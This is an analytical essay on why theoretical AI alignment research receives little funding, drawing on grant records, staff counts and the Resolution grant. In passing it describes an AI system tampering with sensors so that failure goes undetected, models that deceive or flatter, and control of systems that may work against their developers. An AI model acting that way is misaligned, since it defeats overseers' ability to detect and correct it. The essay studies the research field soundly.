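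The 1.5% figure also assumes that nobody new arrives, but recruitment can matter as much as renewal. If newcomers replace everyone who leaves, and half of them are theorists, the theorists' share settles at 20%. If only a tenth are theorists, it settles at about 3%.

Changing what counts as a result would help too. In the comments on *The Field of AI Alignment*, several people suggested that researchers write up their failed attempts. If funders accepted a careful account of why an approach fails, such as the mathematician's counterexample, theorists might win renewal 60% of the time instead of 20%. After three rounds, they would then make up 30% of the researchers still funded from the original group.

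One junior researcher commented that they had stopped chasing papers to spend more time learning, and would have done so sooner if short grants had not required visible progress. Another commenter, who defended MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with mentors, wanted some participants to have one or two years to explore without the pressure of six-month grants. These few people chose to comment in a discussion of this complaint, so we can't infer how common the experience is. Their comments suggest that the effect starts earlier than the table shows, because people choose safer projects before any funder has turned them down.

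### Recruitment, AI companies and avoidance

Wentworth thinks selection is the largest part of the explanation, but he also blames recruitment for bringing in too few people who can make progress on the hard problems. In his view, most newcomers came through effective altruism clubs at universities and were fairly ordinary science and engineering students. He thinks the hard problems need roughly the technical knowledge of a physicist a few years past a doctorate, who has more mathematical tools to borrow from other subjects. He wants to recruit physicists and give them a community mostly separate from the current field.

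Wentworth agrees that Alice was getting nowhere and wants someone else to take her place, so he is not asking funders to keep paying her. A funder who responded to his essay only by giving every theorist a longer grant would miss this point.

Wentworth's account of recruitment is probably his weakest factual claim. A commenter with figures from MATS replied that undergraduates made up only about a fifth of its recent participants. Other readers asked whether physicists who had tried these problems had made any progress. His main example was ILIAD, a theory conference where he met people who saw ways to approach the problems, but who had not necessarily made progress on them.

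AI companies have their own reasons to prefer some kinds of research. Wentworth imagines a chief executive who wants to build advanced AI first but also needs a safety strategy. The executive consults one expert who thinks alignment is very hard and incompatible with a race, and another whose views can, with some stretching, justify racing. He adopts the second expert's views as company policy. Even a reviewer who disliked the essay agreed that companies have an incentive to think alignment is easy. That incentive would increase the number of experimenters even without grantmakers.

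Wentworth also thinks researchers avoid hard problems even without pressure from funders. He describes Carol, who is working on ELK when she realises that an AI system could tamper with its sensors and make a failure undetectable. She briefly wonders how to manage without trustworthy sensors, sees nowhere to start, and goes back to something easier. Afterwards she says that the easier problem is a useful step, or that near-term AI systems will solve the harder one.

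One commenter doubted that this happens, because people in the field win approval by pointing out new difficulties. Another replied that researchers used to admit openly that the real problems were too hard and that they needed to eat and have friends. The larger problem is that Carol can't easily refute this explanation. Her reasons may be good, but Wentworth expects people who are avoiding a problem to offer similar ones, so a funder would still have to judge whether the easier problem is a useful step.

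### Replies to Wentworth

Several critics answered that it is right to prioritise problems by how tractable they are. One commenter had always sympathised with the drunk who looks for his keys under the streetlight, since he could at least find them if they were there. If the keys were 20% likely to be under the light, he would certainly find them there. If they were 80% likely to be in the park, but it was so dark that he would find them only 5% of the time, searching there would give him a 4% chance of success, compared with 20% under the light. But the joke depends on the drunk knowing that he lost his keys in the park, whereas alignment researchers disagree about where a solution is likely to be found.

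The lists of core problems that Wentworth relied on all differ, and Paul Christiano once published 27 disagreements with Yudkowsky's list. One critic concluded from this disagreement that most theorists must be wrong about something important, and that a theorist who refuses to give up may spend years on an irrelevant problem or a hopeless approach. The critic guessed that such stubbornness had set back alignment research about as much as streetlighting had. This is a good reason not to fund one theorist's agenda indefinitely, but it isn't a reason to prefer experiments. A funder who doesn't know which problems are central could equally well support several theorists who disagree.

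Another commenter objected to the choice of examples, arguing that the known theoretical objections to ELK and debate don't prove that either is impossible, and that a combination of imperfect methods might still work. This seems right about ELK, because ARC's counterexamples rule out only methods that must succeed in every case. Alice may have given up too early, and Bob's small results may be worth more than Wentworth thinks.

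Leo Gao, an AI researcher, sympathized with the complaint but said that most work in any field is poor, partly because of bad incentives, and a few people do good work anyway. Wentworth replied that he was worried instead that the most popular work in alignment is the poor work. Gao answered that this had also been true of research on making AI more capable. Many academics disliked GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, and hardly anyone noticed an early paper on how performance improves with scale, but both turned out to be very important.

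The two then agreed on more than the essay suggests. Gao thought interpretability might eventually solve important problems, and Wentworth said the field could plausibly be on track to handle the core ones if it had about ten times as long as it seems to have. Interpretability is largely experimental, so Wentworth is not simply objecting to funders supporting experiments. A funder who moved money from interpretability to any available theorist might make things worse by Wentworth's standards.

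Another explanation is that experiments became popular because deep learning succeeded. On this view, the early theorists made assumptions that did not fit neural networks, such as unlimited computing power, and researchers sensibly moved to systems they could test. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* (2023) applied similar reasoning to Christiano's work at ARC, arguing that alignment would probably advance through experiments because nearly all progress in deep learning had come that way, often through crude tricks. One of Wentworth's commenters quoted a 2017 post by Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, who argued that inventions usually come before the theory that explains them, as steam engines came before thermodynamics.

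Defenders of theory replied that unlimited computing power is a standard simplification, which machine learning researchers use when they prove that neural networks can approximate any function. They also argued that anyone trying to predict what a superintelligent system would do ends up relying on theoretical arguments, because nobody has such a system to test. LeCun's examples are limited because people could build many steam engines and learn from the ones that exploded, but they might not get a second attempt with a sufficiently capable AI system.

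Some critics say theory is popular because speculating about ideal agents is pleasant, especially for newcomers, while experiments involve much more drudgery. At least one early contributor to agent foundations has said that he finds the subject extremely fun and leaves it to others to decide whether it deserves money. Carol, in Wentworth's story, also ends up working on what feels comfortable. Neither account is much evidence about the value of the work, because people can enjoy important research and avoid useless research.

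MIRI's history may also have put people off theory. A commenter whom MIRI had once supported thought its goals in agent foundations were essential to alignment, but criticised it for engaging too little with earlier research and for being poorly organised. The commenter said that when MIRI in effect declared defeat, many people concluded that any similar approach was doomed.

### Theorists who reject the dismissal

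Some theorists wanted more support for their work but disagreed with Wentworth's attack on everyone else's. One organiser of the ILIAD conference called mathematical research on alignment neglected, tractable and possibly crucial, but thought blanket dismissals of other work were unfair to a lot of solid experimental research, and would antagonise people and make theory harder to defend. The organiser expected that if theory succeeds, it will be by engaging with ordinary work on real systems. Another participant in the ILIAD community added that researchers who disagree with the mainstream should show they can do better, since a concrete experiment or model is one of the main ways to find out that a beautiful idea is wrong.

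One theorist made a more useful argument for funders, accepting that experimental work is valuable but asking where one more researcher would help most. If hundreds of people already run experiments and only a few work on foundations, the next theorist may contribute more than the next experimenter, even if the average experimenter contributes more than the average theorist. A funder can accept this without believing that anyone is working on the wrong problems.

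### What each explanation predicts

These explanations are not exclusive, but they predict different patterns in what funders approve and refuse.

| Explanation | Grant records | Rejections | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection at renewal | Theorists win first grants as often as experimenters, but fewer later ones | Mostly at renewal, for lack of results | A gradual decline with each round of grants |
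| Deliberate choice of tractable problems | Theorists win fewer first grants too | Funders doubt the problem, even if the applicant is strong | A change after funders review the arguments |
| Success of deep learning | Experiments grow quickly, while theory may not shrink | Funders doubt that the theory applies to neural networks | A shift after major advances in language models |
| Recruitment | Few theorists apply, but they succeed as often as others | No unusual pattern | A shift as training programmes grow |
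| MIRI's retreat | Fewer applications in agent foundations especially | No unusual pattern | A decline after MIRI's announcements in 2020 and 2023 |
| Theory's appeal | Theorists keep applying, or carry on without pay | Funders find the work far from real systems | Theory outlasts the evidence for it |

Open Philanthropy's published reasons fit deliberate choice better than an unnoticed selection effect. In 2016 it doubted the relevance of MIRI's work as well as its progress, and in 2025 it openly discouraged work on agency as less tractable than its popularity suggested. Wentworth's case also fits the selection model poorly, because the LTFF renewed his support and one of its managers wanted to give him a sort of tenure. But even in the invented example, a few theorists remain after every round, and outsiders are much more likely to hear of them than of those who left.

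Alice moved to governance without applying for another grant, so no funder ever rejected her. Grant records would show only that her grant ended, and someone would have to ask her to find out why she left.

Measurement can also influence which problems researchers choose, before any funder decides about renewal. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested whether AI systems can do alignment research. Because progress towards aligned AI is hard to measure, the study used ten failures, such as deception and flattery, that public benchmarks already cover. The best automated methods significantly reduced these failures. Using existing benchmarks was sensible for an experiment, but if automated researchers are mostly given problems that already have benchmarks, they could strengthen the streetlight effect even if funders treat theory generously.

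The most informative comparison would be between researchers on six-month grants and researchers who don't depend on short grants, such as tenured professors. If both groups moved from theory to experiments at the same time and to the same extent, renewal decisions probably weren't the main cause. Wentworth's model would look much stronger if only the grant recipients moved, although professors also differ from them in age, training and how much they enjoy mathematics.

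## What grant records and counts of researchers show

If funders' criteria pushed researchers from theory into experiments, theory's share of money and staff should have fallen. Grant records show where money went, and yearly reviews of the field estimate how many people work on each approach. These sources make it fairly clear that theorists are a small minority, but they don't show whether funders are the reason.

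### What grant records can measure

A grant record usually gives a recipient, an amount, a date and a short description of the purpose. Open Philanthropy recorded its 2019 and 2020 grants to MIRI as general support. At the time, MIRI was working on agent foundations and on its undisclosed project, which involved a lot of programming. Counting both grants as theory would overstate theory's share of Open Philanthropy's spending, but excluding them would leave out the oldest theory group in the field.

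The picture also depends on whether one counts grants or dollars. From 2019 to 2021, the LTFF gave twelve grants totalling $415,000 to MIRI, Turner, Wentworth, Shimi, Daniel Demski, Gietelink Oldenziel and the three theorists Zhu recommended. Coefficient Giving's 2026 grant to Resolution was about 385 times that total. If these thirteen were the only theory grants, nearly all of them would be small, but Resolution would have more than 99% of the money.

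*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024), a yearly list of research agendas, was meant to show funders what others had already paid for and how much, but this proved hard. The next edition, Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), names many funders but does not give a total for public funding.

In 2023 the compilers did give some rough amounts. Those listed under theory ranged from $33,200 for Rubi Hudson's work on AI predictors to very roughly £50 million for a plan, partly backed by the British government, to use mathematical proof to check an AI system's actions against a detailed model of the world. The total for theory therefore depended largely on whether the second project was counted. By 2025 the list had a separate category for such plans, "safety by construction", so a funder comparing the two editions could have seen a steep fall in theory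 funding even if no grants had ended.

Information about who funds the work is incomplete too. Arb Research listed no funder for seven of its nine theory agendas, including agent foundations and the agenda ARC works on. But Open Philanthropy gave ARC $1.25 million in 2022, so a blank in the list doesn't mean nobody has paid for the work.

### How many people work on theory

The staff estimates are more useful. Arb Research sorted a year of technical AI safety work, up to November 2025, into about 70 agendas and estimated how many full-time staff most of them had. It spent about two hours on each agenda, and Coefficient Giving paid for the project. The totals below are sums of these estimates. Where an estimate is only a minimum, such as "100+", the total is a minimum too.

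| Group of agendas | Full-time staff | Papers and posts listed |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | 14–73 | 65 |
| Interpretability | 384–934 | 202 |
| Training and controlling current models | At least 811 | 222 |
| Evaluations of models | At least 361 | 183 |
| All other groups | 72–260 | 100 |

Theorists make up at most about 4% of the staff, using the highest figure for theory and the lowest for everything else. More than 500 of the others work at AI companies on teams that train unreleased models to behave well. Without them, theory's share could be as high as 6%. Theory accounts for about 8% of the listed papers and posts.

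Arb gave no staff estimate for agent foundations or for several experimental agendas. Counting ten people in agent foundations would raise the 6% figure to 7%. The totals also count some people twice, such as Wentworth, who appears under both natural abstractions and the theory of how advanced agents behave.

The number of theory researchers is probably nearer the bottom of its range than the top. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* listed Alex Altair's agent foundations group as having 1 to 10 people, and someone in the group corrected this to two. Six of the theory agendas in the 2025 edition have the same range. If each had two people, theory would have only 20 to 25 in total. Two is too low for ARC's agenda, for which Arb named five researchers, but the true total could easily be below 40.

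The larger uncertainty is about what to call theory. Arb put singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics that relates what a network learns to the geometry of the settings that fit its training data, under interpretability. It gave game theory for several AI systems and safety by construction each a group of their own. Counting all three as theory would raise the highest possible share, excluding the company training teams, from 6% to 17.5%. Neither figure is wrong, but a reader who saw 6% in one report and 17.5% in another might conclude that theory had nearly tripled.

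Some theoretical problems also become experimental ones. ARC described the problem of eliciting latent knowledge in 2021 using an imaginary vault and no experiments. By 2025, Arb counted 20 to 40 people trying to extract what language models know, and listed them under interpretability. Their work partly results from ARC's conceptual research, but it appears in a headcount only as experimental research.

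Arb admitted that it mostly captured "legible work on legible problems", meaning problems that people can already write papers about. It would miss a theorist who spent 2025 trying and discarding definitions without publishing anything. The count therefore has a milder version of the bias that Wentworth attributes to funders, and it probably makes theory look somewhat smaller than it is. But there would have to be a great many uncounted theorists to close a gap this large.

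### A falling share without a falling number

A small share doesn't show that theory has shrunk. Arb thought the field was growing by around 20% a year. Suppose, for illustration, that 50 theorists work in a field of 500 people. After five years of growth at that rate, the field would have about 1,240 people. If no new theorists joined, their share would fall from 10% to 4%, even if all 50 stayed and funders renewed their grants.

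Few agendas appear in both the 2023 and 2025 lists. The compilers estimated that two people were working on Vanessa Kosoy's mathematical theory of agents in 2023 and three in 2025. For natural abstractions, they guessed two in 2023 and between 1 and 10 in 2025. Their estimate for the attempt to work out how neural networks function, piece by piece, rose from about 80 to between 100 and 200. The ranges are wide enough that the theory agendas could have doubled or halved, but the lists show no sign of a collapse.

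The number of papers in Arb's list is a poor measure of growth, and the list is better used for finding research. The count rose from about 200 links in 2023 to 800 in 2025, partly because Arb searched harder. Arb used language models to help sort more than 3,000 links, and a reader found that one entry, on an experimental agenda, gave three real papers made-up titles. Arb corrected the titles, and the error hardly affects the totals.

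### Whether almost nobody works on alignment

In June 2026 Chi Nguyen and Peter Barnett, who both work on AI safety, claimed that almost nobody in the field works on alignment. Someone they talked to had assumed that a large part of the AI safety community was directly trying to work out how to align superintelligent systems, and they wanted to correct this impression. They later called their original title unnecessarily provocative.

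Nguyen and Barnett counted people who try to make superintelligent AI systems share human values or follow human instructions. They left out most research on evaluations, risk assessment, policy and control (getting useful work safely from a system that may be working against its developers). They thought research on understanding misalignment should perhaps count in part. They acknowledged that training today's models to behave well might help with more ambitious alignment, and that some people hope to use well-behaved models to align later ones. They took no position on whether the field should change, and said neither of them worked on alignment.

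Paul Christiano replied that a few hundred people probably do what he would call direct alignment work, which is fewer than people might think but far more than almost nobody. He counted research on supervising capable systems, how training generalises, interpretability, and provoking models into misbehaving. He thought that excluding incremental work because it may not scale indefinitely would stretch the definition.

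| Kind of work | Nguyen and Barnett | Christiano |
|---|---|---|
| ARC's theory | Counts | Counts |
| Debate between AI systems | Counts | Counts, as a way to supervise capable systems |
| Interpretability | Mostly indirect | Counts |
| Training current models to behave well | May help, but mostly indirect | Counts |
| Building misaligned models in order to study them | Perhaps counts in part | Among the best ways to work on alignment |

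Arb's estimates are compatible with both claims. The narrow definition includes only people working on the theory agendas and debate, who number a few dozen. Adding interpretability brings the total to several hundred. Most of the disagreement about numbers is therefore about which rows of the table to include.

The two sides also disagreed about whether work on current models will help with superintelligent ones, a question no count can settle. Christiano had heard the arguments that it won't and found them unpersuasive. Another participant pointed out that what people call alignment research varies with whether they think alignment is easy, moderately hard or extremely hard. A headcount based on any of these definitions therefore depends on a forecast about AI, much as the advisers' verdict on MIRI did in 2016.

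The exchange is weak evidence about the share of work that is theoretical, because neither definition separates theory from experiments. Nguyen and Barnett included debate, which researchers often study by experiment. One commenter thought this was inconsistent, arguing that debate is only a way of producing training rewards and doesn't scale indefinitely. Another asked why ARC's speculative form of interpretability counted when research that builds on current methods did not. People who cite "almost nobody works on alignment" as evidence that funders abandoned theory are misreading the claim, which is about how ambitious the research is, not whether it is theoretical.

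Christiano did see a change over time in what people worked on, with much more investment going into incremental improvements than into methods that would work at any level of capability. He thought this was partly because people had become more interested in aligning slightly superhuman systems first. He also thought that machine learning researchers, policymakers and the effective altruism community were underrating foundational work, and that there was a real chance other methods would fail as AI improved. He founded ARC, which does foundational work, so he has an interest in this view, but he defended the experimental majority in the same comment.

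### The grant to Resolution

The largest recent investment in alignment theory began in the same month. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of UK AISI, and Daniel Murfet, head of research at the nonprofit Timaeus, launched an organisation with colleagues from both places. They called it Sequent but soon renamed it Resolution. At OpenAI and DeepMind, Irving had helped establish training on human ratings, now a standard method. Murfet had left a tenured post in pure mathematics to apply singular learning theory to alignment. The group from UK AISI had run the Alignment Project.

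Resolution planned to have 40 to 80 staff within two years, mainly in Berkeley. It wanted to raise $100 million to $150 million at first, and at least ten times as much if it could show that it was successfully exploring many lines of research. It argued that no large alignment organisation focused on theory, and that small ones could not afford the engineers, security and computing needed to affect the most advanced models before superintelligence arrives. It also argued that researchers who share ideas only every six months would have few chances to combine them in time.

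Resolution's research areas include the complexity theory behind debate, singular learning theory, the kind of explanations ARC looks for, and game theory, under which it lists agent foundations. For example, game theory might show that two debating AI systems are safe once neither can gain by changing its strategy. That result would be useless if training never brought the systems to that point, so Resolution wants learning theorists to find out which such points training can reach. It also plans experiments throughout. A grant to Resolution would therefore fund both theory and experiments, and would be hard to classify as either in a database.

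In July Resolution announced a grant of $160 million from Coefficient Giving, somewhat above the top of its first target range. Coefficient Giving is initially the only funder. The process took six weeks from the first conversation to confirmation. The base grant is $108 million, and the other $52 million depends on hiring success and computing needs. The base includes a small budget for grants to other groups, which Resolution plans to spend on alignment research and on infrastructure shared with the rest of the field.

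Resolution's announcement does not explain what persuaded the funder, but it was probably a familiar kind of evidence. The founders had long records in both theory and machine learning, already had two working teams behind them, and had described a route to real systems. They had no solution yet and said that every one of their research bets might fail. Resolution also counts finding obstacles that show why alignment is hard as a possible result of the grant. As with ARC's early prediction for ELK, this makes it difficult to say what would count as failure.

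In 2016 Open Philanthropy commissioned detailed expert reviews of MIRI's work before awarding it $500,000. The Resolution grant was 320 times as large, and it shows that a major funder can commit such a sum to work that includes theory without waiting for a theorem or a benchmark result. The speed doesn't by itself show that the assessment was careless, because six weeks is enough for experts to read a few papers, and people at Coefficient Giving may have known the founders' research for years.

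The announcement doesn't divide the money between theory and experiments, and the division would depend on whether computing used for theory counts as theory. Resolution wants to pay for AI models to do mathematics. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it spends 40% of the $160 million on staff (half of that on theorists), 30% on models that reason about theory, and 30% on computing for experiments. Theory receives $32 million if only the theorists' pay counts, or $80 million if the models count too. Either amount is more than twice the $14.6 million MIRI received in four grants from 2016 to 2020.

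More money for theory will not immediately produce a proportionate increase in theorists. Resolution's first researchers came from UK AISI and Timaeus, and Arb had already counted people at both. Resolution acknowledged that experienced researchers were scarce and that it might compete for them with other new groups. It did not plan to recruit people who need substantial mentoring, and worried that they might lose opportunities as a result. If it hires 30 theorists, 20 of them from smaller alignment groups, the field gains only ten and those groups have to find 20 replacements. A young theorist in Alice's position would still need a short grant or a mentor elsewhere.

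### Testing the explanations against the timing

The dates of the main calls and grants give a rough test of the rival explanations for theory's small share.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2016 | Open Philanthropy doubts the relevance of MIRI's theory and gives it $500,000 |
| 2017 | Open Philanthropy gives MIRI $3.75 million over three years |
| 2019–2020 | MIRI receives two more grants, of $2.65 million and $7.7 million |
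| December 2020 | MIRI reports that its undisclosed project has largely failed |
| October 2021 | Open Philanthropy calls for projects that work with deep learning, for which it later awards $16.6 million |
| November 2022 | Open Philanthropy gives ARC $1.25 million over two years |
| 2023 | MIRI turns towards policy |
| 2025 | Open Philanthropy's new call includes two areas of theory but discourages research on agents; UK AISI opens a call that puts theory first |
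| July 2026 | Resolution announces a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving |

Open Philanthropy's yearly support for MIRI rose with each grant after the 2016 review, from $500,000 in the first year to about $4.4 million a year in 2020, even though MIRI had few public results in those years. If Open Philanthropy had cut theory because it deliberately chose more tractable problems, this support should have fallen. Its doubts limited the first grant but did not stop MIRI from growing. The increases also count against a simple version of the claim that theorists lose their funding at renewal, at least for the best-known group.

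After 2020, it is much harder to tell why a funder turned to experiments. OpenAI released GPT-3, a large advance in language models, in the middle of that year. MIRI assessed its undisclosed project in December, and the deep learning call followed ten months later. A funder might have turned to experiments because language models had improved, because MIRI had failed, or because it had always preferred problems with visible progress and now had more of them to choose from. Any of these reasons would have led to the same call at about the same time.

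The success of deep learning does explain, better than the other accounts do, why experiments grew so much while the surviving theory agendas stayed about the same size. Christiano's explanation in the June discussion was that as AI improves, the problems of current models come closer to the long-run problems people worried about, so incremental work looks more attractive. A funder that always asks which project will help most would support more experiments each year as models became more relevant, without changing its criteria.

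Someone in the same discussion thought theoretical alignment was in a slump because people had wrongly assumed five years earlier that human-level AI would require fundamental insights into intelligence. Christiano disagreed about the history. He had written a decade earlier that large neural networks might reach human level without such insights, and that research on this possibility should probably be the largest part of alignment. ARC's theory fits language models, since ARC plans to apply its methods to them. Any slump is therefore mainly in theory that did not start from neural networks.

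MIRI also did this kind of work. It was the main employer for agent foundations, but some researchers stayed in the subject after it withdrew. Abram Demski, Sam Eisenstat and Scott Garrabrant, who had all done theory at MIRI, still had work in Arb's 2025 lists. By 2026 MIRI reportedly had a very small alignment research team. Its withdrawal can explain why agent foundations lost its main institution, but not why so many more people work on interpretability than on all of theory.

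AI companies explain more of the overall imbalance. Using the lowest estimates, about 680 of the roughly 1,640 people in Arb's count work on agendas that AI companies mainly pay for, and grantmakers' criteria did not create those jobs. Arb also estimated that safety teams make up less than 5% of the staff at each of five large companies, so a company that becomes even slightly more interested in safety can add more experimenters than a large philanthropic programme can.

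Companies leave out some experimental research too. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) found few or no papers from them on designing systems to be safe from the start, the risks of many AI systems interacting, or deliberately building misaligned models for study. It forecast little improvement in the companies' incentives in these areas. The last area is experimental, so a preference for experiments over theory does not fully explain the gaps. The companies may have preferred work that helps with their own products. The finding is two years old, and by 2025 Anthropic had published tests of lie detection on a set of dishonest models.

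Resolution complained that most safety research at the companies had narrowed to too few approaches, most of them purely experimental. Resolution competes with the companies for researchers, so it has a reason to describe their work this way, though Arb's figures lend the claim some support.

The return of funding for theory, through the Alignment Project's awards and the grant to Resolution, is hard to reconcile with the strongest form of the charge against funders, that their criteria make it impossible to support theory without measurable results. But both funders asked for theory with some route to real systems, and Resolution also promised experiments, automation and fast feedback. The grants are therefore consistent with a milder charge, that funders' criteria favour theorists who can connect their work to machine learning. Someone studying agents in general, alone and without an experiment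 to propose, would have found less funding available in 2026 than the $160 million suggests.

Resolution gave two reasons for the timing. AI models had recently become able to make real progress on theory, and funding for AI safety was growing. It hoped for much more money from the OpenAI Foundation and from philanthropy after Anthropic goes public. Growth in AI safety funding could give theory more money without increasing its small share, for example if funders doubled every budget.

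### Who is missing from the records

Grant records list winners, and the same list of winners can come from very different decisions. Suppose a database shows 10 theory grants and 90 experimental ones. The applications behind them, with invented numbers, might have been any of these:

| Theory applications | Experimental applications | Success rate for theory | Success rate for experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
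| 100 | 300 | 10% | 30% |
| 30 | 270 | 33% | 33% |
| 20 | 450 | 50% | 20% |

In the first case the funder is much harder on theory, in the second it treats theoretical and empirical work alike, and in the third it favours theory. We can tell these cases apart only by looking at the rejected applications. Even then, the theory proposals might have been worse on average, so the funder would also need reviewers' opinions of their quality.

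Equal success rates would not show that a funder treats theory fairly either, because its criteria can discourage theorists from applying. In 2025 Open Philanthropy told researchers interested in agents to choose another topic if they could. A theorist who followed this advice and proposed an interpretability project would be recorded as an experimenter, and one who decided not to apply would be missing from the records.

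Staff counts have a similar gap. Arb's list shows who was active in 2025, but not who left theory, when or why. Readers can't tell from it whether a researcher left after losing a grant or after becoming convinced that experiments were more important. It also offers no comparison with professors and others who don't depend on short grants.

Funders already hold much of the missing information. UK AISI received more than 800 applications for the first round of the Alignment Project, and Open Philanthropy ran its $40 million call in the same year. Each funder could publish how many proposals it received in each research area and how many it rejected at each stage, without naming anyone. UK AISI listed theory first, while Open Philanthropy attached warnings to part of it. The comparison would not be exact, because the two calls attracted different people and UK AISI was looking for academics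 from other fields. But if theorists made up a third of the applicants to one call and a twentieth to the other, that would be strong evidence that the wording of a call makes a difference.
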